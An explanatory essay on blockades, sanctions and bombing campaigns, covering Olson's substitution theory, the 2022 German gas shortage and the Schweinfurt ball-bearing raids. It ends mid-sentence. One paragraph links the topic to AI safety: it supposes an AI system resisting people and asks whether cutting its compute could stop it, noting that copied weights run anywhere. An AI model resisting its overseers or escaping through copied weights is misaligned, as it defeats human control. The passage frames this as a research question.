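# Blockades, sanctions and resource denial campaigns against adaptable adversaries

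## What a resource denial campaign is

A resource denial campaign is a sustained effort to keep an opponent from getting, making or moving something it needs, such as food, oil, machine parts or computer chips. The denying side cuts off the resource, and the target must do without it or find a way round. Britain and France raided each other's merchant shipping on and off from 1688 to 1815. The Allies cut Germany's overseas trade in both world wars, and Western governments have restricted trade with Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Methods have changed over those three centuries, but targets still adapt, usually in more ways than the denying side allowed for.

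### Law and force

An embargo is a legal ban on trade with the target in some or all goods. It is one kind of sanction. Sanctions are legal bans on dealings with a target, and may also cover loans, investment and bank payments. A blockade uses warships, aircraft or mines to physically stop the target's trade. Strategic bombing attacks the economy behind the front, including factories, railways and ports, so it can disrupt what the target makes at home as well as what it buys abroad.

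Economic warfare and sanctions differ mainly in how they are enforced. Broadberry and Harrison's *Economic Warfare and Sanctions since 1688* defines economic warfare as armed attack on an opponent's economy, including blockade, bombing, commerce raiding and sabotage. Only the laws of war restrain it, if anything does. Sanctions are peacetime measures that governments impose by legislation and civil courts enforce, with armed force at most in support. An embargo therefore binds only the people and firms within reach of the denying side's law, and traders elsewhere may go on selling. A blockading navy can stop those traders' ships too, but it risks a dispute with their governments.

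Blockades and sanctions overlap. In the nineteenth century the great powers sometimes mounted a "pacific blockade" against a country they were not at war with. During both world wars the belligerents also used threats and inducements to win the trade of neutral countries, which amounted to wartime sanctions. The United States kept sanctions on Iran for two decades before it added a naval blockade in 2026, as Duncan Weldon recounts in Engelsberg Ideas' *How to wage economic warfare*. The target may also reject the denying side's label, as when Vladimir Putin called the first Western sanctions of 2022 "akin to a declaration of war".

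Campaigns also differ in purpose. *Economic Warfare in Modern History* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2023) borrows a distinction from Francesco Giumelli, a scholar of sanctions. A coercive sanction penalizes some conduct, and the target can escape the penalty by changing course. A constraining sanction is unconditional and leaves the target with fewer resources. Wartime blockade and bombing are constraining, while threatening a blockade beforehand is coercive. A constraining campaign can therefore succeed even if the target government never changes its mind, whereas a coercive one has failed if it makes the target poorer but no more willing to yield.

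### Supplies and earnings

A denying side can attack the things the target needs, or it can attack the export earnings that pay for them. This choice can determine whether it blocks or allows a particular cargo. In 1809 and 1810, when British harvests were poor and Europe had grain to spare, Napoleon licensed wheat exports to Britain even though he was trying to ruin its trade. Weldon's essay in Engelsberg Ideas attributes this to the mercantilist doctrine of the time, which held that exports strengthened a state by bringing in gold and silver, while imports weakened it by draining them. Napoleon had closed European ports to British goods to cut Britain's earnings, and selling it wheat drained its bullion further.

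By the First World War the emphasis had moved to imports. Britain tried to keep food and war materials out of Germany, and Germany used submarines to try to do the same to Britain. Economists influenced by John Maynard Keynes later developed national accounts, which gave this approach a clearer rationale. A country at war cannot use more than it produces and imports, however much gold it holds. If its enemy reduces that total, it can keep up its war effort only by taking more from civilians. Long-range bombers then made it possible to attack domestic production directly.

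The same shift took place during the four years of the American Civil War. The Union first blockaded Southern exports, chiefly cotton, to undermine the Confederacy's finances. Later it focused on keeping out munitions, ships and manufactured goods. Sanctions can likewise target either money or supplies. Broadberry and Harrison cite the historian Nicholas Mulder, who contrasts a "Treasury theory" of draining the target's currency with an "Admiralty theory" of draining its resources. The League of Nations tried both against Italy in 1935. The later sanctions on Rhodesia and South Africa aimed mainly at exports and credit; on the supply side, both countries' weak point was imported oil.

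An attack on earnings takes effect after a delay, because the target can keep buying until its reserves run out and its lenders stop lending. A planner needs to estimate when each will happen.

### Why denial belongs to long conflicts

Cutting off a target's steel reduces its ability to replace its tanks, but only direct attack can destroy the tanks it already has. Broadberry and Harrison therefore describe economic warfare as an attack on fighting power tomorrow, not today. If one side can win on the battlefield this month, the other's output next year is irrelevant. Denial starts to matter when neither side can win quickly and the conflict becomes one of attrition, in which each side tries to wear the other down through accumulated losses.

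One analysis, drawing on the historian Phillips O'Brien, traces the losses of the Second World War back through several stages. Armies lost equipment in battle, and they lost more while deploying it. Earlier in the process, factories left weapons unfinished because production had stopped. Earlier still, the enemy destroyed some factories, and others could not be built. Economic warfare mostly affected production and the building of capacity, far from the front. Sanctions can affect a regime's political survival in a similarly indirect way, by shrinking the funds it uses to reward supporters and pay for repression.

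The denying side needs time as well. In the First World War, Germany took nearly three years to build up its fleet of operational submarines (Harrison, *Economic warfare*), and almost half of all Allied and neutral shipping losses came as late as 1917. Governments also hesitated before attacking civilian property and the trade of neutrals. These delays make denial a poor tool for a sudden crisis. *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2025) found no immediate success in any of the eight historical studies it compared, though it mentions a few small states without powerful allies that backed down quickly when an overwhelming coalition threatened them.

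### The belief in a quick collapse

Before 1914, influential writers thought industrial economies were too fragile to survive the loss of their trade. Harrison says they pictured the economy as a chain of fragile links that would fail if any link broke. Jan Bloch and Norman Angell are the usual examples. Both thought modern economies were fragile, but their forecasts were more complex than the quick collapse that later accounts say they predicted.

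Bloch, a Warsaw banker who spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war, told the journalist W. T. Stead that the future of war was "not fighting, but famine". *Is War Now Impossible?*, the 1899 English abridgement of the study, argues that rapid, accurate rifle fire and smokeless powder would drive armies into trenches, where neither could decisively defeat the other. Bloch expected a long war, and cited the Prussian field marshal Moltke's opinion that it could not be decided in under two years. Meanwhile, each government would have to feed a vast army without the trade that had helped to feed its people. Without foreign wheat, Germany would have lacked bread for 102 days of 1895, and mobilisation would shrink its harvest by taking at least half of its strongest farm workers. Britain grew only enough grain for three months' bread a year. Bloch doubted that city populations would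 put up for long with doubled food prices and idle factories.

So Bloch expected hunger to end a long war, not to cause a collapse within weeks. Broadberry and Harrison find in both writers an unspoken assumption that economic strangulation would work fast even if the fighting dragged on. Some of Bloch's remarks do suggest this, such as his warning that a single cruiser on a major trade route would send British food prices up enormously. He was right about the trenches but wrong about who would go hungry. He thought Russia, which exported four million tons of grain a year, was the best placed of the powers, but Harrison points out that the worst food shortages came in the more agrarian economies.

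In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1910) argued that war between industrial countries was futile, though he said it was still possible. He reasoned that modern wealth depended on credit and on exchange between specialised producers, so a conqueror who wrecked the enemy's finances would wreck his own. If a German army looted the Bank of England, for example, the resulting panic would ruin German banks. To show how specialised production had become, he wrote that if a rail strike cut off an English county for forty-eight hours, whole sections of its people would face famine.

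Yet he mocked the idea that defeat at sea would starve Britain's forty million inhabitants. He conceded that Germany might be able to stop Canadian wheat from arriving, but saw no reason for it to do so, since its own people would gain nothing. The submarine campaigns of the First World War showed that this reasoning was weak, because a government at war may accept a loss to itself if it expects to inflict a larger one.

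Governments and commanders acted on cruder versions of the belief. In 1861 the Confederacy withheld its cotton, expecting idle mills to force the North to recognise it and bring Britain to its side. German naval leaders thought six months of unrestricted submarine warfare could starve Britain into surrender. In the 1930s the same belief made Britain and France timid. They thought even limited sanctions might ruin an economy, and they held back against Italy and Japan for fear of a wider war. In the spring of 2022 many observers expected Russia's economy to collapse quickly. In each case the economy kept going because people could move a scarce good from its least important uses to more important ones, as the economist Mancur Olson explained.

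### What targets do instead of giving in

Broadberry and Harrison found that targets rarely chose to give in or to suffer the damage, although planners have tended to assume that these are the only two choices. The targets in their cases had many others.

| What the target does | Cases |
|---|---|
| Draws on stocks | Germany, after Allied bombers hit its ball-bearing plants in 1943 |
| Economises, or finds substitutes | Britain and Germany in both world wars; South Africa, which built a synthetic oil industry |
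| Reroutes or conceals its trade | Germany in the first months of the First World War; Rhodesia under United Nations sanctions |
| Finds new allies | Italy, which drew closer to Germany after 1935; Cuba, which turned to the Soviet Union |
| Conquers suppliers and markets | Japan in East Asia; Germany in eastern Europe |
| Defends its ships and factories | British anti-submarine warfare; German air defence |
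| Retaliates against the other economy | German submarine warfare in both world wars |
| Escalates to win quickly | Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's on the Soviet Union, both in 1941 |

Targets combine these responses. In the First World War, Britain simultaneously protected its shipping, used the remaining cargo space more sparingly, cut consumption of imported goods and grew more food. Military responses may work faster than economic ones, and they are tempting because denial works slowly. A government that expects to be weaker in two years has a reason to fight now, with the forces it already has. A planner who models only the target's factories and stockpiles will miss this incentive.

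A target that expects to be cut off can use any of these options in advance. In the 1930s, Germany, Italy and Japan all expected a blockade. They replaced imports with home production and planned conquests to gain control of food and raw materials. Much of the adaptation therefore came before the blockade, which makes the blockade's own effect hard to measure.

In preparing this way, the three governments eliminated the imports that were easiest to replace or do without. Their remaining imports were increasingly goods they could not produce at any price, such as oil for all three and high-quality iron ore for Germany. Losing one more shipload therefore hurt more than it would have before, even though their smaller total trade made them look safer. Civilians had also begun to go without before the war, so there was less left to take from them later.

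Every response on the list requires some sacrifice, even when it succeeds. The regime usually protects its own priorities and shifts the burden to people with less power, which Broadberry and Harrison call the "displacement effect". In Rhodesia and South Africa, much of the burden fell on African workers. An embargo aimed precisely at a government's revenue or weapons plants may therefore reduce what ordinary households eat. A target that appears to be coping may also be using up reserves it will need later.

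### Why the question now concerns AI

The two resources that matter most here are compute and model weights. Compute is the processing power developers need to train and run AI systems, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. Model weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and AI safety researchers ask whether people could cut off an AI system's compute to stop it if it resisted them. Chips are physical goods from a small number of factories, so an embargo on them is fairly traditional. Weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model wherever there is enough compute.

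## Forecasting how much a shortage will hurt

Mancur Olson thought it was a mistake to forecast the damage from a shortage by starting with a list of goods that the target cannot do without. He developed this argument in the early 1960s, first to explain why bombing Germany's ball-bearing plants had done so little to its war production, and then in a book on how Britain had fed itself through three major wars.

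### Why no good is essential at the margin

Nearly every good has many uses, some vital and some trivial. Grain is used for bread, but also for beer and pig feed. A country that loses a tenth of its grain can brew less beer and keep fewer pigs instead of eating a tenth less bread. Olson argued that a shortage falls on these marginal, or least important, uses. The harm therefore depends on how much those uses mattered, not on how vital the remaining supply is, as long as that supply still arrives.

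Olson argued that no good is more essential than any other at the margin. Households and firms keep buying a good until another pound spent on it would be worth no more to them than a pound spent on something else. Losing the last pound's worth of food therefore does about as much harm as losing the last pound's worth of anything else. A column in VoxEU quotes his view that necessities differ from luxuries in "the type of use", not the type of good.

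Olson expected economic warfare to fail mainly when the target was rich and the denying side stopped only part of the supply. A poor country eats most of its grain as bread and has few pigs to give up, and a cut of nine tenths would reduce the bread supply in any country. His argument also assumes that prices or rationing move the remaining grain from breweries to bakeries.

### How Britain fed itself

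By 1914 Britain and Ireland produced only a fifth of the wheat they consumed, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Food and Nutrition (Great Britain and Ireland)* (2025). This dependence had alarmed Bloch. But Britain also had land in reserve, because farming had shrunk before the war and much of the land was underused, as Phillips (2018) points out in *Organization of War Economies (Great Britain and Ireland)*. Livestock grazed 36 million acres, while crops took up only three million. The same land could feed about four times as many people if used for crops instead of grazing cattle, according to estimates in History Today's *Policing the Ploughs*.

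The government began its campaign to plough up pasture in December 1916, and soldiers, prisoners, schoolchildren and policemen helped farmers do the work. By 1918 they had turned nearly three million more acres over to grain and root crops and raised output of crops such as cereals and potatoes to 57% above the pre-war level, according to Everyday Lives in War's *The Police as Ploughmen*. That was still short of the government's target, and NFU's *Farming and the First World War food supply* puts the extra land at only 2.5 million acres.

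Britain also stretched its wheat. From April 1917 millers had to turn 81% of the grain into flour, and by spring 1918 they were turning 92%, which gave about 14% more flour from each ton. People ate less meat and sugar and more bread and potatoes. Phillips reports that at the worst point, in 1917, the average diet had only 4% fewer calories than in 1913.

The bread was almost black, the price of a loaf had doubled by 1917, and consumption of sugar, butter and cheese halved over the war. Historians still disagree about the effect on health, though several think working-class diets improved because wages rose and the state distributed food more evenly.

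The Second World War was a harder test. Nearly two thirds of the calories that people in Britain ate came from abroad, and German submarines, along with the shortage of shipping, had halved food imports by 1942. These figures come from Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*:

| | Before or early in the war | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food imports per quarter (million tons) | 5.5 (October 1939 to June 1940) | 2.7 | 3.0 |
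| Wheat harvest (million tons) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Potato harvest (million tons) | 4.9 | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| Pigs (millions) | 4.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Poultry (millions) | 74.4 | 57.8 | 50.7 |
| Calories per person per day | 3,000 | 2,900 | 2,800 |

Farmers doubled the wheat and potato harvests while the number of pigs fell by more than half. Adult death rates rose in 1939 and 1940, but by 1942 they were below the pre-war level.

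The real shortage was of space on ships, and Britain could save that in ways that had little to do with food. Olson estimated that home production and the plainer diet saved 50 million tons of shipping capacity, nearly two years' worth of peacetime imports other than oil. Britain also saved space on iron and steel. Weir's *German Submarine Blockade, Overseas Imports, and British Military Production* shows that iron ore imports fell from 5.2 million tons in 1939 to 1.9 million in 1942. British mines made up the difference, and Britain began to import finished steel, which takes up far less room than the ore needed to make it. Britain had also re-exported 7% of its imports in 1938, and it could drop that trade without losing any of its own supplies.

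A planner who looked only at tonnage sunk would have missed most of this. Weir cautions that the losses still did some harm to Britain's war effort. Britain had mobilised so fully that it had no spare civilian output to absorb the whole loss, so some of the missing imports must have meant fewer weapons. Weir claims that a 10% fall in imports reduced output by less than 10%, and by even less from late 1942, when Britain was shorter of workers than of materials.

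### Putting a number on the loss

Olson's argument has a simple mathematical form, usually named after the economist Charles Hulten. If firms buy an input until the last unit adds just as much to output as it costs, then for a small cut

$$\text{percentage of output lost} \approx \text{input's share of costs} \times \text{percentage of input lost}.$$

If oil makes up 4% of an economy's costs and the denying side cuts the oil supply by 30%, the rule gives a loss of 1.2% of output. It gives the same loss for wheat or paper with the same cost share and the same cut, which matches Olson's conclusion.

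A 30% cut isn't small, though, and each further barrel comes out of a more valuable use than the one before. How quickly the damage grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily other inputs can replace the missing one. At zero there is no replacing it, and production needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. Economists often use a production function in which this elasticity, $\sigma$, stays constant:

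$$\frac{Y}{Y_0}=\left[(1-s)+s\left(\frac{E}{E_0}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y/Y_0$ is output as a fraction of its old level, $E/E_0$ is the fraction of the input that remains, and $s$ is the input's share of costs before the cut. All other inputs stay the same. With $s$ at 0.04, $E/E_0$ at 0.7 and $\sigma$ at 0.5, both exponents equal −1. The bracketed term is 0.96 + 0.04/0.7, or 1.017, so output is 1/1.017 of its old level, a loss of 1.7%. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $(E/E_0)^s$, and when $\sigma$ is zero, output falls by the same percentage as the input.

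| Elasticity of substitution | Output lost after a 10% cut | After a 30% cut | After a 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7.2% | 29% |
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Hulten's rule predicts the harm from a 10% cut fairly well unless substitution is impossible. For larger cuts, the forecast depends heavily on whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 or 0.1, and even more on whether it is 0.1 or zero. Economists have few past cases of large, sudden cuts from which to measure it.

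A planner can check an assumed elasticity by working out the price it implies. At 0.1, a 30% cut in supply of an input that makes up 4% of costs would make it about seventeen times as expensive relative to output and raise its share of costs to 51%. At 0.5, the price would only double. If the planner expects the target's firms to change their methods, close a plant or buy the finished product elsewhere before paying seventeen times the old price, then 0.1 is too low.

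David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out in general when Hulten's rule fails. The rule is exact for a tiny change, and their correction depends on how the input's cost share moves as the input gets scarcer:

$$\Delta \ln Y \approx s\,\Delta \ln E + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{ds}{d\ln E}\,(\Delta \ln E)^2$$

If the share rises as supply falls, as it does whenever the elasticity is below 1, the loss is larger than the rule gives. If the share falls, the loss is smaller. Because the correction grows with the square of the cut, it is negligible for small shortages and can dominate for large ones. (For very large cuts even the corrected formula is too low, and one has to solve the full model.)

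In a whole economy, how much that share changes depends on several elasticities, which measure how easily each buyer along the supply chain can switch to substitutes, and on whether workers and machines can move to where the shortage is worst. An input that is hard to replace does less damage if the economy can quickly put more people to work producing it. Baqaee and Farhi found that such effects could make the energy crisis of the 1970s about three times as damaging as Hulten's rule would suggest.

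### The German gas debate of 2022

On 7 March 2022, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, nine economists published a forecast of what would happen if Germany lost its Russian energy. In *What if?*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022) thought that Germany could buy oil and coal elsewhere, but that gas would be difficult to replace. Russia supplied 55% of Germany's gas. They assumed that other suppliers could make up only about 5 of those percentage points, and that generating electricity from coal or nuclear power instead of gas could free another 20. Homes, services and industry would have to absorb the rest, a cut equal to 30% of German gas consumption.

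Using a model of many linked industries based on Baqaee and Farhi's work, they put the cost at 0.2–0.3% of national spending. They didn't fully trust the model's elasticities, so they also ran the simple production function above with an elasticity of 0.1, which is lower than the published estimates of 0.2 to 0.4 for households and up to 0.5 for industrial heat. This pessimistic case gave a loss of 2.2% of GDP. They published a range of 0.5% to 3%, assuming the government and the central bank would prevent a wider slump in demand.

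German industry expected something far worse. Martin Brudermüller, who ran the chemical company BASF, warned of the worst crisis since the Second World War. Studies financed by trade unions and business associations forecast losses of 6% to 12% of output. Much of the alarm was about cascades, in which a halt at the chemical plants would stop the factories they supplied, and then the factories those supplied. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that the economists' use of mathematical models was irresponsible, and Germany kept buying Russian gas.

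Russia then cut off the gas anyway, reducing the flow through the main pipeline in June 2022 and stopping it at the end of August. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023) report in *The Power of Substitution* that Germany used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in previous years, with industry down 26% and households down 17%. GDP still grew by nearly 2% in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated. Output in the industries that used gas most intensively, such as chemicals and glass, fell by up to 20%, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. The losses did not cascade through the rest of industry, partly because manufacturers could import the gas-intensive materials that German plants had stopped making.

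Some critics argued that Germany survived only because it had filled its storage with Russian gas over the summer. Moll and colleagues calculated that if the gas had stopped at the end of March, storage would have been uncomfortably low at the end of the winter but still about 25% full, instead of 65%.

They also show that much of the disagreement came from a small difference in the assumed elasticity. A 20% cut in gas reduces production by 20% if the elasticity is zero, but by only 2.7% if it is 0.05. The 2.7% figure is low partly because gas makes up only about 1% of German costs in their example. If the share were 4%, the same cut and elasticity would reduce production by 6.7%.

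Two of the retrospective's authors had helped write the original forecast, so they were evaluating their own work, but their case against the gloomiest predictions is still strong. A 12% loss would be right only if German GDP had been on course to grow by about 12% with the gas. No one can observe how the economy would have done if Germany had kept its gas, so the data can't show whether the true loss was nearer 0.5% or 3%.

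Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecasters had been right, but gave much of the credit to good policy. Forecasts like theirs assume that the government leaves people a reason to save the scarce input. A government that holds the price down for everyone without rationing the input can turn a manageable shortage into a serious one.

The German case is also less discouraging for planners of denial campaigns than it looks. Russia could withhold its own gas but could not stop American tankers from delivering gas to terminals in the Netherlands. Germany was a rich country facing a partial cut, with world markets open to it, and Olson expected denial to fail under those conditions. GDP is also a poor measure of hardship, since German real wages fell sharply in 2022 even as output grew.

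### Why each round of adaptation costs more

A campaign of several years is harder to forecast than a single cut. Time makes substitution easier in one way, because firms can replace furnaces and farmers can plough new land. But Britain could plough up the same pasture only once, and Germany, Italy and Japan had already used up their easiest substitutes before the Second World War began. The table above gives a sense of how fast output losses then grow. With an elasticity of 0.1, losing the first 10% of the input reduces output by 0.7%. Going from a 10% cut to a 30% cut reduces output by another 6.5 percentage points, and going from 30% to 50% reduces it by another 22.

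In the First World War, Germany replaced imported nitrates with synthetic ones, cotton with wood fibre, and coffee with ground acorns. By 1917 and 1918 hunger was widespread, which Harrison takes as a sign that the country was close to the limit of how far it could adapt. Britain started with richer diets and more spare land, and it still had access to Atlantic trade, so it never came as close to its limit.

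The bombing of Germany in the Second World War gives a rough measure of the same process. Harrison and Voth compare Germany's war production with what its factories could have made, counting the monthly output of early 1942 as 100. From April 1941 to March 1943 bombing caused no shortfall. Over the next fifteen months the shortfall averaged 16 points a quarter, and from July 1944 it averaged 123. It grew almost eightfold between the last two periods, while the tonnage of bombs dropped on economic targets grew only three and a half times. Better choice of targets explains part of the difference, but Germany also had less left to draw on. Civilians were already consuming a fifth less in 1943 than in 1939, and the regime could take only so much more from them.

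A forecast that extends the first two years of a campaign will therefore tend to understate the later damage. The same figures do not support expecting the collapse in 1941.

### When a forecast of collapse would be right

Olson's own example of substitution reaching its limit was German oil. Germany had almost no oil of its own and was already making fuel from coal to replace imports. In August 1944 it lost the Romanian oilfields. Repeated bombing of the coal-to-fuel plants pushed supply below consumption, and by December the army was planning its Ardennes offensive around fuel it hoped to capture from the Allies.

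To forecast a collapse like that, the forecaster has to show that the cut will cover nearly all of the supply, including whatever the target would switch to, and that it will last longer than the target's stocks and the time it needs to build an alternative. Dependence on the input isn't enough, since Britain depended on foreign wheat and Germany on Russian gas, and neither collapsed. The target must also have few marginal uses left to cut, because it is poor or has already cut them in earlier rounds, or something must be stopping it from moving supplies to where they matter most, such as broken railways, hoarding or badly designed price controls. Harrison (2020), in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, adds that the effect of any one loss depends on how the whole economy adjusts, and notes that nobody has built a model of wartime Germany that could test this.

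Without evidence for these conditions, a planner should start from Hulten's rule and raise the estimate if the cut is large or the elasticity is low. For an input with a 4% cost share, a 30% cut would cause a bad recession even at a pessimistic elasticity of 0.1. Output would fall by a quarter or more only if the target lost nearly half of the input and the loss lasted.

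## Choosing what to deny: ball bearings and the search for a bottleneck

Olson chose ball bearings as his example because American planners had risked hundreds of bombers to attack their production. In 1943 the planners were looking for a bottleneck in the German economy, an input that is hard to replace and that much other production depends on. They compared the alternatives with some care before settling on bearings, so the disappointing result is more instructive than it would have been if they had chosen carelessly.

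### The industrial web

American airmen had been thinking about bottlenecks since before the war. The Air Corps Tactical School, where the army trained its air officers, taught an "industrial web" theory. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The USSBS’ Eye on Europe* explains that the theory compared an economy to a spider's web, in which a disturbance in one part would spread to all the others. A few bombers could then do enormous damage if they struck the right industries. This suited an air force that expected to start with few aircraft and believed it could hit individual factories in daylight.

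The economist Wassily Leontief had developed a way to look for those strands. His input-output tables record how much each industry buys from every other. Harrison and Voth describe his work, which he continued during the war at the Office of Strategic Services, an American intelligence agency, as the main framework for American targeting. Planners looked for the goods that the widest range of war industries needed. Leontief's model assumes that each product takes its inputs in fixed amounts:

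$$Y=\min\left(\frac{x_1}{a_1},\frac{x_2}{a_2},\dots\right)$$

Suppose $Y$ is the number of tanks a factory can build, $x_1$ is its supply of bearings and $a_1$ is the number of bearings in each tank. If a tank takes 100 bearings and the factory has 6,000, it can build at most 60 tanks, however much steel it has. This is the zero-elasticity case from the previous section. The tables are a good guide to who buys bearings, but they record purchases made when bearings were plentiful, so a planner can't tell from them which buyers could manage without bearings.

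### The case for ball bearings

Ball bearings use steel balls between two rings to let a shaft turn with little friction. Nearly every kind of modern weapon contained them. About half of Germany's output came from plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt, and much of the rest from a few other sites, including Erkner near Berlin, Cannstatt in Stuttgart and Steyr in Austria. The Eighth Air Force's *Plan for the Build-up and Employment of the Bomber Offensive* (1943) calculated that destroying the chosen plants would eliminate 76% of production, and predicted "immediate and critical repercussions" for tanks, aircraft, artillery and diesel engines.

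A small group of economists in London, the Economic Objectives Unit, had helped to make this case. They visited British factories to learn which processes were vulnerable, and cleaned captured German bearings to record their markings. Rostow, in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*, recalls that they also studied oil, synthetic rubber, copper, aluminium, steel, textiles and grinding wheels. Bombing bearing production seemed to be the way to damage war production as a whole with the least effort. Oil and transport involved hundreds of targets, too many for the bombers available in 1943.

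In April 1943 the economists estimated that even if bearing production stopped completely, German fighter strength would take five months to fall by half and tank strength nine. They assumed that Germany had 2,000 fighters in front-line service and was losing 650 a month, so without replacements half would be gone in six or seven weeks. Germany had 10,000 tanks and was losing 1,000 a month, so half of those would be gone in five months. The economists then added several months to each figure to allow for bearings and parts already in stock or on their way to assembly plants.

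They also thought Germany would almost certainly shield fighter production from the shortage. For these reasons they insisted that the bombers attack persistently and keep the industry crippled. The Eighth Air Force agreed on paper, writing in its plan that after a successful first attack on bearings it would have to concentrate immediately on the remaining plants.

### The raids of August and October 1943

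On 17 August 1943 the Americans sent 376 B-17 bombers into southern Germany, but 146 of them bombed an aircraft factory at Regensburg instead of Schweinfurt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), which drew on captured German records, says that 200 bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 of them were lost. In a second attack on 14 October, Germany shot down 62 of 228 bombers and damaged 138, leaving 28 unharmed.

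Those losses amounted to 18% of the attackers in August and 27% in October. The Americans could not keep replacing aircraft and crews at that rate, so they suspended raids beyond the range of their escort fighters and left Schweinfurt alone for four months. Britain's night bombers could have continued the attack, but Correll recounts in *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) that their commander, Arthur Harris, adamantly opposed bombing the town.

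Schweinfurt's output in September was 35% of its earlier level, according to the Survey. Since the town made about half of Germany's bearings, the national loss would have been about a third. In his memoir *Inside the Third Reich*, Albert Speer (1970), Hitler's armaments minister, puts the loss at a similar 38% after the August raid and at 67% after October. The 67% can hardly be a national figure, because Schweinfurt's share of production was too small. It probably describes the plants that the bombers hit.

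In February 1944 the Americans returned with long-range escorts. Within four days Allied bombers attacked Schweinfurt, Steyr and Cannstatt twice each, and further raids followed. After six weeks, production of bearings more than 6.3 centimetres across had fallen to 29% of its pre-raid level. The attacks stopped again at the beginning of April.

### Why weapons production did not fall

Germany got through the first weeks on its stocks. The armed forces had stored bearings as spare parts, and factories held their own supplies. Speer says these lasted six to eight weeks, roughly until the October raid. After that, workers carried each day's output to the assembly plants, often in knapsacks.

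The bearing plants recovered faster than the damage to their buildings suggested. The Survey found that bombs did far less damage to machines than to the factories around them. Germany also appointed a commissioner who could requisition whatever workers and materials the industry needed.

Engineers also reduced demand for ball bearings by redesigning equipment to use plain bearings, in which a shaft slides inside a smooth, lubricated sleeve. Olson made this substitution the centre of his explanation in his 1962 study. Ball bearings had been plentiful before the raids, so manufacturers had put them in many machines where plain ones would have worked. Once these users switched, the remaining supply could cover the much smaller number of essential uses. According to VoxEU's account of the study, Germany also rebuilt bearing capacity in safer places, which took labour and capital from the rest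 of the economy even if the weapons plants did not go short.

Sweden itself supplied only a small share of Germany's ball bearings. Golson (2012), in *Did Swedish ball bearings keep the Second World War going?*, estimates that Swedish-linked firms provided about 58% of German supplies, but most of that came from their subsidiaries in Germany, which bombers could reach, and only about 10% from direct Swedish exports. Speer says his attempts to import more from Sweden and Switzerland had little success. Golson also concludes that either Britain or Germany could have replaced lost Swedish bearings only through long-term industrial change, which suggests that substitution was harder than Olson implied. Quality was one difficulty, since bearings made from domestic materials instead of Swedish steel failed much more often in both countries, according to another VoxEU column.

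Moving the plants did little to save Germany during the worst months. Speer had ordered the arms industry to prepare for dispersal in December 1942, but hardly anything happened because regional Nazi leaders did not want bomb targets in their quiet towns. After the October raid he tried again, planning to spread production among villages near Schweinfurt and towns further east. In January 1944 officials were still discussing a move into caves, and in August his representative was still complaining of delays. Harris overestimated the dictatorship's efficiency and was confident that the Germans must have dispersed so important an industry long before.

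Bearing production had returned to its earlier level by the autumn of 1944. The Survey found no evidence that the attacks had "any measurable effect on essential war production". Speer agreed that no tank, aircraft or other weapon had gone unbuilt for lack of bearings, and said that arms production had risen 19% between July 1943 and April 1944.

Some evidence suggests that the effect was greater than zero. EUCMH (2022), a military history website, reproduces an interrogation in which another German said that the industry had recovered only on "a modified scale" and that a shortage of bearings had helped to delay jet aircraft. German arms output also stopped growing from the summer of 1943 until early 1944. However, Harrison notes that the historian Adam Tooze blames this pause mainly on British bombing of the Ruhr, which began months before the first Schweinfurt raid. The evidence rules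 out the crisis that the planners expected, but not a modest loss.

### Would faster raids have worked?

Speer thought the Allies had chosen the right target and given up too soon. When the Royal Air Force questioned him in June 1946, he said that a concerted campaign would have seriously weakened arms production after two months and stopped it after four. He said the bombers would have had to hit all the bearing plants at the same time, including those in France and Italy, and repeat the attack three or four times at two-week intervals, whatever photographs of the plants showed. After that, they would have had to return every two months to prevent rebuilding.

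He had made the same complaint in a signed statement in July 1945, saying that the delay after the first raid had given Germany time to take precautions. The pauses plausibly did help Germany, since stocks were running out by October and the repairs needed time. The Survey similarly concluded that only continuous attacks could have knocked out a single industry with the weapons of 1943 and early 1944. The whole bearing campaign used about 12,000 tons of bombs, half of one per cent of what the Allies dropped in the air war.

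But the Americans could not have flown Speer's campaign in the autumn of 1943. At October's loss rate, they would have lost more than 70% of their original force in four raids. They also had too few aircraft to attack every plant at once. The Eighth Air Force's plan had called for 1,192 heavy bombers by October. According to the plan, three quarters of the required force could achieve less than half the result.

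The raids of February and March 1944 came closer to what Speer described. They cut production of the larger bearings by 71%, yet by Speer's own account no weapon went unbuilt. This supports Olson's view that the essential uses needed far less than Germany's normal output. But six weeks may have been too short for the shortage to reach the assembly lines, and Speer believed that continued attacks would soon have left Germany at its "last gasp".

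Speer's forecast of a standstill also allows for little further adaptation, much like the London economists' calculation that production would stop once stocks and parts ran out. Speer shared their general theory, and had urged Hitler to bomb the power stations on which Soviet industry depended. He was also inclined to predict collapse. In August 1943, after the bombing of Hamburg, he told officials that the supply industry was close to total collapse, yet it kept going. Harrison has questioned the factual basis of what Speer told the Allies about the effects of bombing, and his motives for saying it.

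Olson explains the actual campaign better than Speer does. Speer may still be right that a nearly complete and lasting cut in the supply of bearings would have stopped some production, since Olson agreed that substitution has limits. By the spring of 1944 the Allies had the escorts to attempt such a cut, but Speer's estimate of four months looks optimistic, and oil was soon a better target.

### Tests for a supposed bottleneck

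Rostow's unit judged possible targets by how large the effect would be, how soon it would reach the front, how long it would last and what it would do to the fighting. These criteria appear in CIA's *Waging Economic Warfare London*. A planner can make the question of timing more precise with a rough formula:

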